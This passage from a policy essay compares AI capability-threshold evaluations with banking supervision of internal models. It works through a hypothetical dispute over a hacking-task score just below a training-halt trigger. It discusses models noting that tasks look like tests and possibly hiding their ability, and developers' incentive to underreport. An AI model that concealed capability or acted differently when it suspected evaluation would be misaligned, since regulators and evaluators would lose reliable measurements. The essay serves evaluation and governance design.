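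Banking has no rule for this, but AI evaluators have partial remedies. The British institute built a more realistic test that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models mentioned much less often that they might be in a test. However, a model might suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to look inside the model as well as at its answers. Records of ordinary use would be the closest equivalent to a bank's daily trading results, since they show what a model does when nobody is testing it.

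### A disputed result

Suppose several countries agree that a developer must stop training larger models once its current model can complete at least 20 of 40 secret hacking tasks. A developer in country A reports 19 successes. Country A's institute inspects the test computers and finds a fault that made four of the failed tasks impossible. After repairs, the model completes all four, raising its total to 23. The institute also notices that in three of the remaining failures, the model wrote that the task looked like a test. Country B's institute repeats the developer's original procedure, gets 19 again and sides with the developer. The developer then asks an international panel to review the method.

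B's result adds little evidence because B's institute copied the procedure, including its fault. Banks' agreement about mortgage securities in 2007 was misleading for the same reason.

Even after the fault is repaired, the score remains uncertain. If the 40 tasks are a sample of all similar hacking tasks, the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% runs from about 42% to 73%. Showing reliably that a true rate of 47.5% was below 50% would take more than 1,500 tasks. The agreement should therefore define the trigger as the score on a particular set of tasks, with a yellow zone below it.

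| Event | Does banking offer a tried rule? |
|---|---|
| The developer reports a result just under the trigger | Yes. In the yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound. |
| A's institute disagrees | Yes. A supervisor can impose limits at once, before the bank makes repairs. |
| B's institute sides with the developer | Partly. A lenient host cannot relax the home supervisor's requirement for the whole group. |
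| An international panel reviews the method | Barely. The European Banking Authority (EBA) can settle such disputes within the EU, but its published binding decisions do not include one on an internal model. |
| The model may have recognised the test | No. |

These rules would let A restrict the developer during the review, provided A's law gave the institute that power and an appeal did not suspend the restrictions. The rules would work less well if A were lenient and B strict. In banking, a strict host supervisor can protect a local bank's depositors by making the bank hold more capital. B could keep the AI model out of its own market, but it could not stop the training in A, and the model could still harm people in B.

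The panel would have little precedent to follow, but it could borrow the EBA's one-month deadline and the Basel Committee's practice of excluding the country under review from the decision. It could reasonably order both institutes to retest the model on repaired computers with new tasks, while A's restrictions stayed in place. But if the model was hiding its ability, both institutes could follow the order exactly and still get the wrong answer.

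### The case for and against the template

The best argument for the template is that bank supervisors have never had perfect measurements. They rely on rules about who has to prove what, who decides until then, and what penalty a firm faces for using a doubtful method. AI institutes also have an advantage over bank supervisors because they can run a test on the same model many times, while a supervisor cannot rerun a year of lending to see whether the defaults were bad luck.

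The best argument against applying the banking approach to AI capability triggers is that regulators have partly retreated from it in banking. Banks' internal models worked best for trading, where results arrive daily. The Basel Committee eventually banned them in areas such as operational risk, where extreme losses were rare and banks had to rely on imagined scenarios. Capability evaluations are much more like operational-risk models than the value-at-risk (VaR) models used for trading. Developers would probably also have a stronger incentive than banks to report low figures. German banks' default estimates were lower where they affected capital requirements, and a developer facing a halt would have far more at stake than a bank facing a somewhat higher requirement.

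This is a strong objection to letting a developer's own score decide whether it has reached a trigger. It is a weaker objection to the rest of the template, because banking also has a standardised approach that does not rely on internal models. The closest equivalent for AI would be a fixed test that the national institute designs and runs. The developer could no longer choose a favourable method, but the institute would need guaranteed access to unreleased models, and tests that the models could not recognise and that would not quickly become too easy.
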